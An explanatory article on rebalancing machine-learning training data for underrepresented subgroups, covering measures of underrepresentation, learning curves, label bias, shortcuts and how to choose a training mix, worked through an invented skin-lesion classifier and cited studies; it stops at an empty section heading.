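# Rebalancing training data with targeted collection or synthetic data, and testing whether the fix works

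## Underrepresentation in training data, and what counts as fixing it

Rebalancing training data means changing which examples a machine-learning model learns from, or how much each example counts, so that the model works better for subgroups or kinds of cases that are underrepresented in the data. A subgroup is a part of a population that shares an attribute such as sex, skin tone, language or hospital. Underrepresentation is common. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on ImageNet recognise some categories, such as "bridegroom", less well in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe.

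In an invented example, developers train a classifier to flag malignant skin lesions in photographs. Of the 10,000 training images, 9,000 come from patients in group A and 1,000 from patients in group B, and malignant lesions are equally common in both groups' images. On a separate test set with 900 malignant lesions from group A and 100 from group B, the classifier flags 90% of those from A and 78% of those from B.

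### Why a small subgroup has little influence

Training needs a loss, a number for each example that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The training procedure averages the loss over all examples and adjusts the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average fastest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, split this average by group. Each group's own average loss enters in proportion to its number of examples, so for the invented classifier

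average loss = 0.9 × (average loss in A) + 0.1 × (average loss in B).

Each training step weights groups A and B by their share of the data. Suppose A makes up 90% of the data and B 10%, and some adjustment to the model would lower the average loss in B by 0.05 and raise it in A by 0.01. The overall average loss would rise by 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.004, so training would move the model in the opposite direction, even though B's loss would have fallen by five times as much as A's rose.

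A conflict like this arises only where the two groups need different things from the model. Much of what it learns from lesions in group A presumably carries over to B. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work through a simple case that separates shared knowledge from a group's own. Two groups follow the same linear formula with *d* shared coefficients, except that each has its own constant. The expected squared error on group *g* is then

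σ² (1 + 1/n_g + O(d/n)).

Here σ² is noise that no model can remove. The term in d/n is the error from estimating the shared coefficients from all *n* examples, and the term 1/n_g is the error from estimating the group's constant from its own n_g examples. This last term adds σ²/10 when the group has 10 examples and σ²/1,000 when it has 1,000. An image classifier may have to learn far more than one number about a group, so it may need many more examples.

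A small subgroup can therefore suffer because it has little effect on the average and because what the model learns about it depends heavily on which few examples are in the training set. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, treat this dependence, which statisticians call variance, as one of three sources of unequal error. The others are a type of model that fits one group badly and outcomes that are harder to predict for one group from the information recorded. More examples mainly reduce variance.

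### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

Rolf and colleagues use γ for a subgroup's prevalence, which is its share of the population on which the model will be used, and α for its allocation, which is its share of the training set. Group B has an allocation of 0.1, but whether it is underrepresented depends on what that share is compared with.

One way to judge whether a group is underrepresented is to compare its share of the training set with its share of the population. If group B makes up 10% of the training set, that is far below its share of a clinic population that is 30% B, but B is not underrepresented by this measure if it also makes up 10% of the clinic's patients.

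A group's share of the data can also be compared with an equal share, which for two groups means half. Group B falls short of half whatever its prevalence. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this type, subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's. The result is 0.8 for the invented training set and would be zero for equal shares. The paper does, however, let practitioners set the acceptable limit according to the population.

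Underrepresentation can also mean that a group has too few examples to learn from, in which case the count matters more than the share. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model may work less well for a group making up 5% of the population even when the data match the population exactly. A group with a smaller share of one dataset can also have far more examples than a group with a larger share of another. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares several datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 1.2% of the training images, which is 56 images, while the smallest group in CelebA has only 0.9% but 1,387 images.

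These meanings call for different fixes. Doubling the hypothetical training set without changing its mix would give group B 2,000 images but leave its share at 10%. Discarding 8,000 images from group A would give the groups equal shares but add no images of group B.

### Imbalance between labels, subgroups and cells

A dataset can also be unbalanced in more than one way. The tables below show three more invented training sets, each with 1,000 lesion images.

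Imbalance between labels:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Imbalance between subgroups:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Imbalance between cells, where a cell is the set of examples that share both a subgroup and a label:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
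|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The last table is the misleading one because its totals are balanced, with half the images from each group and half malignant. A model could still classify 900 of the 1,000 images correctly without looking at the lesion, by calling every image from group A malignant and every image from group B benign. It would miss every malignant lesion in group B.

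Yang and colleagues make nearly the same division, under the names class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation, and add the case of a subgroup with no training examples. Real datasets can combine these problems. CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray collection, has the first three. Its largest subgroup holds 299,089 of the 338,134 training images, and its smallest holds 574. The distinction matters in practice. When the researchers ran 20 training methods on 12 datasets without subgroup labels, existing methods did better than ordinary training on spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly any better on attribute imbalance.

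Wang and colleagues study software that scores pupils' written answers in science. In their data, high-scoring answers by English language learners make up 3.76% of that group's answers and less than 1% of all answers. Collecting a thousand more answers at random from these pupils would add only about 38 high-scoring ones, and the other 962 would strengthen the link in the training data between a learner's English and a low score. In such a case, collection needs to target high-scoring answers by English language learners, because adding more of the group's answers at random may do little.

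*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models the problem formally by keeping each positive example from group B in the training data only with some probability β. The damage can be abrupt. Suppose a good model would call 100 cases in B positive, of which 80 are positive and 20 are negative because of noise. If only one in five of the positives stays in the data, 16 remain against the 20 negatives, and a model that minimises training errors will call all these cases negative.

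The skin-lesion example has one ninth as many malignant lesions from group B as from group A. The imbalance is therefore between the two groups, and group membership alone doesn't help the model predict the label.

### What the average hides

The 90% and 78% in the example are true positive rates, which medical papers call sensitivity. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model catches. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, here the benign lesions it calls malignant. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that flagged every lesion would score 100% on both.

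The classifier catches 810 of the 900 malignant lesions in group A and 78 of the 100 in group B. Its overall true positive rate is

(810 + 78) / 1,000 = 0.888.

That figure is close to group A's 0.90, so it does not reveal the classifier's weaker performance on group B. The gap, meaning the difference in a performance measure between two subgroups or between the best and the worst served, is 12 points. The classifier misses 10% of malignant lesions in A and 22% in B. Worst-group performance, the figure for the subgroup the model serves worst, is 0.78, with some uncertainty because it rests on only 100 lesions. The average also depends on who is in the test set. With equal numbers of malignant lesions from each group, the same classifier would score 0.84.

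The invented gap is realistic. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to recognise tumours, whether benign or malignant, on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical skin photographs. Its true positive rate was 9 percentage points lower for patients with very dark skin than for those with lighter skin.

A model's average loss can stay nearly constant while its loss on particular groups changes. Rolf and colleagues trained models on skin-lesion images from patients under 55 and patients of 55 or over, varying the mix while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Loss over the whole population rose sharply once the older patients' share fell below a fifth. It varied little across the middle of the range, though the losses of the two age groups could still change considerably there. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity"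 for a low average loss that coexists with a high loss in a small group. The paper adds that this disparity can reinforce itself, because people whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which further shrinks their share of later data.

With more than two subgroups, a single performance gap can't capture all the differences between them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023), a study of skin images, therefore reports the worst subgroup's performance and how far it falls below the best subgroup and the average.

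### Three aims that can conflict

Fixing the classifier could mean raising the true positive rate for the worst-served group, closing the gap between groups, or raising the average. Four invented replacements show how these aims differ. All figures are true positive rates on the same test set, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points.

| | Group A | Group B (worst served) | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
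| Original | 90 | 78 | 12 | 88.8 |
| Model 1 | 93 | 78 | 15 | 91.5 |
| Model 2 | 95 | 82 | 13 | 93.7 |
| Model 3 | 86 | 84 | 2 | 85.8 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 86 | 4 | 89.6 |

Model 1 raises the average but does not improve results for group B. Model 2 improves results for both groups but widens the gap between them. Model 3 nearly closes the gap and improves results for B, but it does worse on A, and the average drops because A supplies nine tenths of the malignant lesions in the test set. Only Model 4 meets all three aims. The gap alone is not enough to judge a fix, because it can also close when results for the better-served group get worse.

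Measures can also conflict with one another. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Reclassifying the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk" would catch more cancers, but it would also raise more false alarms and lower overall accuracy. They consider this trade-off reasonable because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan, and they propose minimum rates that a system must reach for every group. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models with higher accuracy in the worst-performing group tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

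For a cancer detector, the best first aim seems to be improving results for the worst-served group, while also watching false positives and the other group's results. These aims don't have to conflict. Chen and colleagues found in case studies on income, hospital mortality and book reviews that collecting more data can often narrow the differences between groups without reducing accuracy.

### The remedies, and how to test them

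Reweighting makes some existing examples count more in training, either by giving them a larger weight in the loss or by sampling them more often. If each image from group B counted nine times, B would have the same total weight as A. The training set would still hold only 1,000 different images of B, so reweighting would add no new information about the group.

Collecting more real examples from the subgroup adds new information. But it takes time and money, and it can be impractical for the categories that most need more examples, as Wang and colleagues found with high-scoring answers by English language learners.

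Generation fills the shortage with synthetic data, which are examples produced by a model or a rule rather than recorded from the world. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that a generative model, or generator, trained only on the original training set cannot add information about people the set doesn't cover, but an external source, such as another hospital's images or a model trained on broader data, may.

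Developers can check whether the remedy made the difference with an ablation, in which they train versions of the model that differ in one ingredient and compare them on the same test data. For example, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built 11 training sets for *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, raising one subgroup's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They kept the sets the same size to separate the effect of the mix from the effect of having more data. The test data must be real and come from the population the model will serve. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers may have the hundreds of examples needed for such a test even when they lack the thousands needed for training.

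## Checking whether more data from the group would help

In the invented skin-lesion example, the obvious explanation for the 12-point gap is the shortage of training images from group B. Wrong labels, poorer photographs or a misleading cue in the images could also cause such a gap, and more images of the same kind might not fix those problems. Developers can test for most of these causes by using the data they already have, doing some extra training runs and carefully labeling a small sample.

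### Where a gap comes from

Chen and colleagues explain a gap by imagining that developers train the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The models' majority verdict on a case may differ from the best possible prediction, which is the one most likely to be right given the recorded information. A group's error then has three parts:

- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction. Two lesions may look identical in a photograph although only one is malignant.
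- Bias is the error that arises where the majority verdict differs from the best possible prediction, for instance because a simple model cannot fit one group's pattern. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not refer to prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises where single models differ from the majority verdict because they happened to learn from different examples.

Each group's average error is the sum of these parts, so

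gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

For yes-or-no predictions, the sum needs an adjustment because when the majority prediction is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance lowers the error in those cases.

More examples from the group reduce variance, and a more flexible type of model reduces bias. Developers can reduce noise only by recording something new about each case, such as a magnified image of the lesion or the patient's history.

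Chen and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes a gap due to unequal noise. To close the gap, differences in bias and variance would have to exactly offset the difference in noise, but the best possible classifier has no bias or variance. Any model without a gap must therefore perform worse than the best possible one for at least one group, unless it has more information about each case. If the best possible classifier missed 5% of malignant lesions in A and 10% in B, unlimited images would still leave a gap of 5 points. Developers could close it by flagging more of B's lesions, but this would cause more false alarms.

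The same paper applies the split to three prediction tasks, and the answer differs each time. The first task is to predict from 32,561 US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, so variance explained part of it. But extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives, where the gap was already about 8 points. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and only 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest recording more specific job categories for executives and managers.

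The second task is to predict deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients made up about 71% of the data, yet Hispanic patients, at about 3%, had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups. Some differences between groups shrank with more data, but among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, and larger training sets did not reliably lower them. For these patients, the researchers recommend adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

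More data helped most in the third task, predicting ratings from 13,244 book reviews, of which 18% were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books towards that figure, the error for women's books fell far below that for men's. Adding more word features lowered the error, but the gap remained.

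Choosing a fix without knowing what causes the gap is risky. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 fairness techniques on seven types of model. The techniques generally reduced the gaps on simulated data that contained the cause each one targets. But when the models predicted strokes from real records of patients with an irregular heartbeat, only 22.3% of the runs with a single technique reduced a gap measure that combines true and false positive rates, and on average the gap grew. Some of this may be chance, since the test set had only 679 Black patients and few of them would have had a stroke, but a technique that works for one cause is still not a safe default.

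### Step 1: Plot a learning curve for the group

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. To plot one for group B, developers keep all 9,000 images from group A and train with 250, 500 and then all 1,000 images from B. They repeat each size with several seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, and average the results on the same test set. Suppose the miss rates, again invented, are these:

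| Training images from B | Miss rate in B |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues assume that such curves eventually follow an inverse power law, α·n^(−β) + δ, in which n is the number of examples from the group. The next section adds a term for other groups' data. For the invented figures, a good fit is

miss rate = 3.8 × n^(−0.5) + 0.10.

The first term shrinks as images are added. The second is a floor made up of noise and any bias that more data would not remove. At 4,000 images, the forecast miss rate for B is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, so collecting 3,000 more images should raise B's true positive rate from 78% to about 84%. Returns diminish quickly, because halving the first term takes four times as many images. With 9,000 images, as many as A has, B's forecast miss rate is still 0.14, compared with 0.10 for A.

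Suppose the three miss rates had been 0.24, 0.22 and 0.22. The classifier would perform as it does today, but the curve would have flattened, and 3,000 more images of the same kind would probably help very little. Developers would then need to tell noise from bias. They can try a more flexible type of model, because noise is the same for every model trained on the same recorded information. If B's miss rate falls, bias was part of the problem. If no model does better, the photographs may not contain enough information, or the labels may be wrong.

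A learning curve fitted to three points can look perfect and still be wrong, because three points can determine all three unknowns in the formula. The test set has only 100 malignant lesions from B. If the last model had missed 23 of them instead of 22, the curve's floor would be about 0.18 and the forecast for 4,000 images would be 0.19. With 21 misses, the floor would be below zero, which is impossible, and the forecast would be 0.11. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulation with known floors, even though they averaged 200 fits at each size. It seems wiser to forecast only one doubling ahead, where the curves for 21, 22 and 23 misses give between 0.16 and 0.21, and to measure again after collecting.

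Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a quicker measure called AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. It needs less than 10% of the data. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on growing samples from each group, and use the shape of the curve to estimate how many examples the group needs. They compare the groups' estimates with the estimate for the pooled data. If pooling makes learning about as easy as it is for the well-represented group, they collect equally from both groups. If the pooled data remain as hard to learn as the harder group's, they collect only from the disadvantaged group. On chest X-rays, collecting data this way narrowed the gaps by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. However, the measure is indirect, because a group whose images are hard to compress may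 not be hard to diagnose.

### Step 2: Test whether it matters whose images they are

A falling curve shows that extra images from B help, but not that they help more than extra images from A, which may be much cheaper to collect. Testing whether B's images help more requires training sets of the same size with different proportions of A and B.

Alloula and colleagues ran this test on four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They split each dataset in several ways, for example by sex, age or type of scanner. They trained a model on a random part of the data, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) at each of the 11 allocations from 0 to 100%. They ran each allocation nine times, combining three starting models with three random splits of the data. They then fitted a straight line to each subgroup's accuracy. The slope of this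 line is the change in accuracy as the allocation rises from 0 to 100%.

The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. In the chest X-rays, the model did as well on older patients after fine-tuning on none of them as after fine-tuning on them alone. The slopes were steepest for skin lesions grouped by the collection they came from. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, the slope for sex was 0.058 in the skin lesions but only 0.004 in the chest X-rays, so the same attribute can matter in one task and hardly at all in another. Slopes were also about twice as steep when a group's allocation was below 10% or above 90%, so a group with a very small allocation may gain more from its first extra images than the overall slope suggests.

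Three common explanations are that rare subgroups gain most, that subgroups with poor starting performance do, or that subgroups with very uneven labels do. Rarity had no significant correlation with the gain in any of the three real datasets. Subgroups with low starting accuracy gained significantly more in the X-rays and the comments, and those with uneven labels did so in the comments. Neither pattern appeared in the skin lesions, though with only ten subgroups there, a moderate one would be easy to miss. A developer can't rely on any of the three explanations to predict which subgroups will gain, but poor starting performance is a reasonable hint.

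Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, which its last layer uses to classify the input. If malignant lesions from A and B produce similar lists, and benign ones do too, what the last layer learns from A will also work for B. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from B.

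They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose that, among cases with the same label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. Take two classifiers whose training sets differ only in allocation. The theorem states that

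|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

The proof relies on each group's representations lying within ε of the pooled ones. Each classifier's accuracy on the group therefore differs from its overall accuracy by at most ε, so between two classifiers, the change in the group's accuracy differs from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 0.05.

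The theorem assumes two labels, a fixed test population and a fixed representation, so only the layer on top of the representation learns from the new mix. It guarantees that allocation matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters much when separation is high. The evidence for a larger effect at high separation is a correlation, which the researchers found in all three real datasets and again when they trained whole models from scratch.

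They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. A penalty during training reduced the separation between chest X-ray subgroups by 13%, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 0.794 to 0.737, and the distance was still 0.87, far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. The penalty may simply have made the model worse at using any data.

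This check helps decide what data to collect. In two large models already trained on more than a million medical images, subgroups defined by type of scan and angle of view differed most, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by type of scan or angle raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital with such a model would do better to look for under-represented types of scan than to balance its data by sex or race.

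For group B, developers would run the current classifier on held-out lesions, compare the two groups' representations separately for malignant and benign lesions, and repeat the comparison with the lesions split at random. The random split matters because small samples inflate the distance. In the skin data of Alloula and colleagues, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random groups seemed more than 0.25 apart. The measure can also understate the distance, because the researchers average it over the separate numbers in the representation and can miss differences that appear only in combinations of them. A low reading is therefore good evidence that allocation matters little, but it doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee.

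### When more images of women did not help women

Two studies of medical images show that a group does not always gain most from its own data. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from two large American collections, NIH and CheXpert. They used one image per patient and kept the training set the same size while making it 0, 50 or 100% female. For some diseases, the share of women had a strong effect. But for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the NIH classifiers did better on men at every share, even when all the training images came from women. The CheXpert classifiers did better on women.

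One earlier explanation for the gap was that breast tissue obscures the lungs in women's X-rays. The researchers tested this by cropping away the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax classifiers on each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the classifiers were trained on. This suggests the problem is in the NIH images or labels, and no change to the training mix would fix it. Swapping test sets takes little effort and is worth trying whenever a second dataset exists.

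Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs in abdominal scans, using scans of only men or only women, and tested each model on both sexes. In one collection of scans, AMOS, the model trained on men outlined women's left kidneys slightly better than the model trained on women, by 1.25% on a measure of overlap with the correct outline. In the other collection, the model trained on women outlined men's kidneys about 6% worse than the model trained on men, so training on men's scans clearly helped there.

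Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than the label "male" or "female". In the collection with the 6% loss, men's kidneys varied more in volume than women's, so training on men exposed the model to a wider range of shapes. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The study made 64 comparisons by sex and age, and about three would look significant by chance alone, so the small advantage for women's kidneys is weaker evidence than the larger loss for men's. If the idea is right, a thousand images of group B from a single clinic could help less than a few hundred from many clinics.

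### Step 3: Check what the labels measure

More data can't correct a label that is wrong in the same way every time. The best-known case is a commercial program for selecting patients for extra care, analysed by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019. Health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program predicted future medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care makes white patients more likely to seek treatment, so they cost more than equally sick Black patients. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting this would raise the figure for Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study covered one program at one academic medical centre,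 as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

An ordinary comparison of error rates would have missed the problem because, as Gulamali and colleagues note, the program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Records from more Black patients would only have helped it predict their low spending more precisely.

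Developers can detect a biased label by comparing the predictions with an independent measure of what they care about. In this case they would take patients with the same risk score and check whether the Black patients were sicker. For skin lesions, they could have a laboratory examine tissue from a sample in each group and compare the results with the labels. If doctors had overlooked cancers more often in group B, the classifier would learn from the training labels to overlook them too, and those misses would be scored as correct against the test labels. Developers with any reason to doubt their labels should do this check first, because the learning curve and the allocation test both depend on the labels.

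AEquity can give an early warning of a problem with the label. Using records from 1,024 patients, Gulamali and colleagues compared Black and white patients in the high-risk category under different labels. With total cost as the label, the estimated number of examples needed differed between the two groups by a factor of about 1.4. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the estimates did not differ significantly. This supports replacing cost as the label, although a count of conditions may have a milder form of the same fault, because patients need access to a doctor to be diagnosed.

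Labelling errors can also hurt results. Software produced the chest X-ray labels from written reports, and it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding" for a patient who was still ill. When Weng and colleagues chose an image with a recorded disease for each patient who had one, instead of choosing at random, test results improved considerably. They take this as evidence of many false "no finding" labels, especially in NIH, the collection with the persistent gap in favour of men. They did not establish that the errors caused the gap.

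### Step 4: Look for shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that is correlated with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the model should detect. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays, and a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that in both NIH and CheXpert, classifiers did worse on patients with only a collapsed lung or only a drain than on patients who had both or neither. The patients with an untreated collapsed lung are the ones who most need the diagnosis. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not remove the link between drain and disease.

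That pattern of errors is a sign that the model relies on a shortcut. Developers can mark which of a few hundred test images contain the suspected cue, then compare the error rate on images where the cue and label agree with the rate on images where they disagree. In photographs of skin lesions, the cue might be a ruler that doctors place beside lesions they already find suspicious.

Sometimes nobody knows which cue to suspect. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used two collections of photographs, one labelled with objects and the other with actions. They removed images until each label occurred equally often with men and with women. To see whether gender still influenced the models trained to predict these labels, they trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in each photograph from a model's output alone. For comparison, they trained another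 classifier to guess gender from the true labels, after adding enough random errors to match the model's accuracy. Their measure of bias amplification is the difference between the two classifiers' success rates.

In the action dataset, guesses based on the model's output were right 76.9% of the time before balancing, against 56.5% for the comparison. After balancing, the figures were 74.8% and 53.2%. Balancing did not shrink the difference, which went from 20.5 points to 21.6. In the object dataset, the difference went from 9.9 points to 10.4, and balancing also discarded almost three quarters of the images and made the model much less accurate.

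The researchers say this happens because balancing covers only what has a label. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of men and women cooking, but children often appear in them too. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, the model will report cooking too often for women.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues probably overstate the amplification somewhat, because their second classifier received the model's detailed scores while the comparison used only yes-or-no labels, which carry less information. A model's output can also reveal gender without containing more errors for one gender. The test is best used as a warning. If the group is much easier to predict from a model's output than from the true labels, developers should look for a cue they have not balanced.

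### Step 5: Work out which links balancing can break

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, set out when balancing can be expected to work. They consider a label and another factor, such as a patient's group or the background of a picture, that go together in the training data. Balancing gives each combination of the two the weight

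P(label) × P(factor) / P(label and factor).

In the weighted data the factor no longer predicts the label. The aim is a model that is as accurate as possible and keeps its accuracy if the link between label and factor changes.

Balancing is guaranteed to achieve this if two conditions hold. First, some part of the input that the factor doesn't affect must contain all the information the input has about the label in the balanced data. Second, that part must not vary with the factor among cases with the same label. For example, in a picture of a cow on grass, the cow's shape should be enough to identify it, and cows should have the same shape on grass as on sand.

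The researchers built small tasks that meet or break these conditions. A model had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones in images with a coloured strip along the top. The strip's colour was correlated with the digit in the training images but not in the test images.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to digit, not balanced | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Colour linked to digit, balanced | 0.88 | 0.84 |
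| Balanced on colour, but a second cue also linked to digit | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Balanced, but colour partly determined by the digit itself | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Balancing worked well in the simple case. It failed when a second cue, a small cross, was also correlated with the digit, because the balancing did not cover the cross. The last case violated the first condition. One colour appeared only when the digit and the hidden factor each had a particular value, so a model could still predict the answer from that colour in the balanced data.

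The effect of balancing also depends on whether the label shapes the input or the input shapes the label. A disease shapes the image, but the text of a product review shapes readers' verdict on whether it is helpful. In a task of this second type, selecting reviews by verdict created a new link between their content and the factor that the researchers wanted to neutralise. Balancing gave higher worst-group accuracy than balancing the verdicts alone (0.40 against 0.09), but lower accuracy on data like the training set (0.57 against 0.66). For such tasks, the researchers recommend leaving the data unbalanced and adding a penalty in training that discourages the model from using the factor.

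Developers rarely know all the causes at work, but they can learn something from how a model responds to different treatments. Schrouff and colleagues tried this by training models to detect blond hair in the CelebA celebrity portraits, where about half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall 0.84. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet raised it further, to 0.73, but hardly changed the differences in error rates between men and women, so a poor representation was not the main problem. They then trained on the original data with a penalty that made the predictions independent of gender among people with the same hair colour, and worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15. In the digit task, a similar penalty had helped when colour and digit were entangled but had done harm when a second cue was present,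 so this result suggests another cue in CelebA too. The researchers found no single attribute that could explain the drop and think that several small ones may combine.

In the invented skin-lesion data, label and group are already unrelated, so the formula gives every image a weight of 1 and balancing them would change nothing. But if most of group B's malignant lesions came from one hospital and most of its benign ones from another, the classifier could learn to recognise the hospital's camera. Balancing would then need to make label unrelated to hospital.

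## Setting the target mix, and reweighting existing data

Once developers have reason to think that more data from a group would help, they must decide how much of the training set should come from that group. The learning curve in the previous section tracked only the group's own examples, but examples from other groups matter too.

### A scaling law for mixed data

Rolf and colleagues therefore use a curve with one more term:

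risk_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g.

Here risk_g is the expected loss on group g, n_g is the number of training examples from that group, and n is the number from all groups together. The terms have these meanings:

- σ_g² · n_g^(−p) is the part of the loss that only the group's own examples reduce. The constant σ_g² sets its size, and p sets how fast it shrinks.
- τ_g² · n^(−q) is the part that examples from any group reduce.
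- δ_g is the floor that remains however much data developers collect.

If developers train a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero, because each model learns only from its own group's data. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the prediction, σ_g is zero and only the total amount of data matters.

### The best mix for the average

The average loss over the population is the sum of the groups' losses, each multiplied by the group's prevalence γ_g. When the total n is fixed, the mix affects only the first term of the law. One more example from group g then lowers the average loss by about

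γ_g · p · σ_g² · n_g^(−p−1).

At the best mix this gain is the same for every group. Otherwise developers could do better by swapping an example from a group with a low gain for one from a group with a high gain. Setting the gains equal gives each group's best allocation:

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / (sum of the same expression over all groups).

Take a group with a prevalence of 10%, one other group, equal σ² and p = 0.5. The exponent is 2/3, and the small group's best share is 0.2154 / (0.2154 + 0.9322), or 18.8%. Other values give other shares:

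| p | σ² of the small group, compared with the large one | Best share for the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | equal | 13.8% |
| 0.5 | equal | 18.8% |
| 1 | equal | 25% |
| 0.5 | four times larger | 37% |

All four shares exceed 10%, even though the aim is only to do well on average, because extra examples have diminishing returns. If the training set matches the population, the large group has nine times as many examples and is on a much flatter part of its curve. At p = 0.5, an extra example improves results 27 times as much for the small group as for the large group. The small group has only one ninth as many people, so its extra example still improves the average three times as much.

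Equal shares are a different matter. Suppose that in the invented skin-lesion example group B makes up 10% of patients and has the miss rate fitted earlier, 3.8 · n^(−0.5) + 0.10. Let A's curve be 3.8 · n^(−0.5) + 0.06, which gives its miss rate of 10% at 9,000 images. With 10,000 images in total, the forecasts are:

| Images from A | Images from B | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | Average over patients |
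|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| 8,120 | 1,880 | 10.2% | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 11.4% | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| 2,100 | 7,900 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The average miss rate is lowest when B supplies 18.8% of the images, and the worst-served group does best when B supplies 79%. Equal shares achieve neither result, though they do minimise the simple mean of the two miss rates, but only because both curves have the same σ². If B's σ² were four times larger, the simple mean would be lowest with 72% of the images from B.

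The second row is probably the most useful for a developer. Collecting 880 of the images from B instead of A barely changes the average but cuts B's miss rate by more than three points. Developers face a similar choice when deciding how many synthetic examples to generate for each cell, or how often to sample each language when training a language model.

### Five datasets and a pilot study

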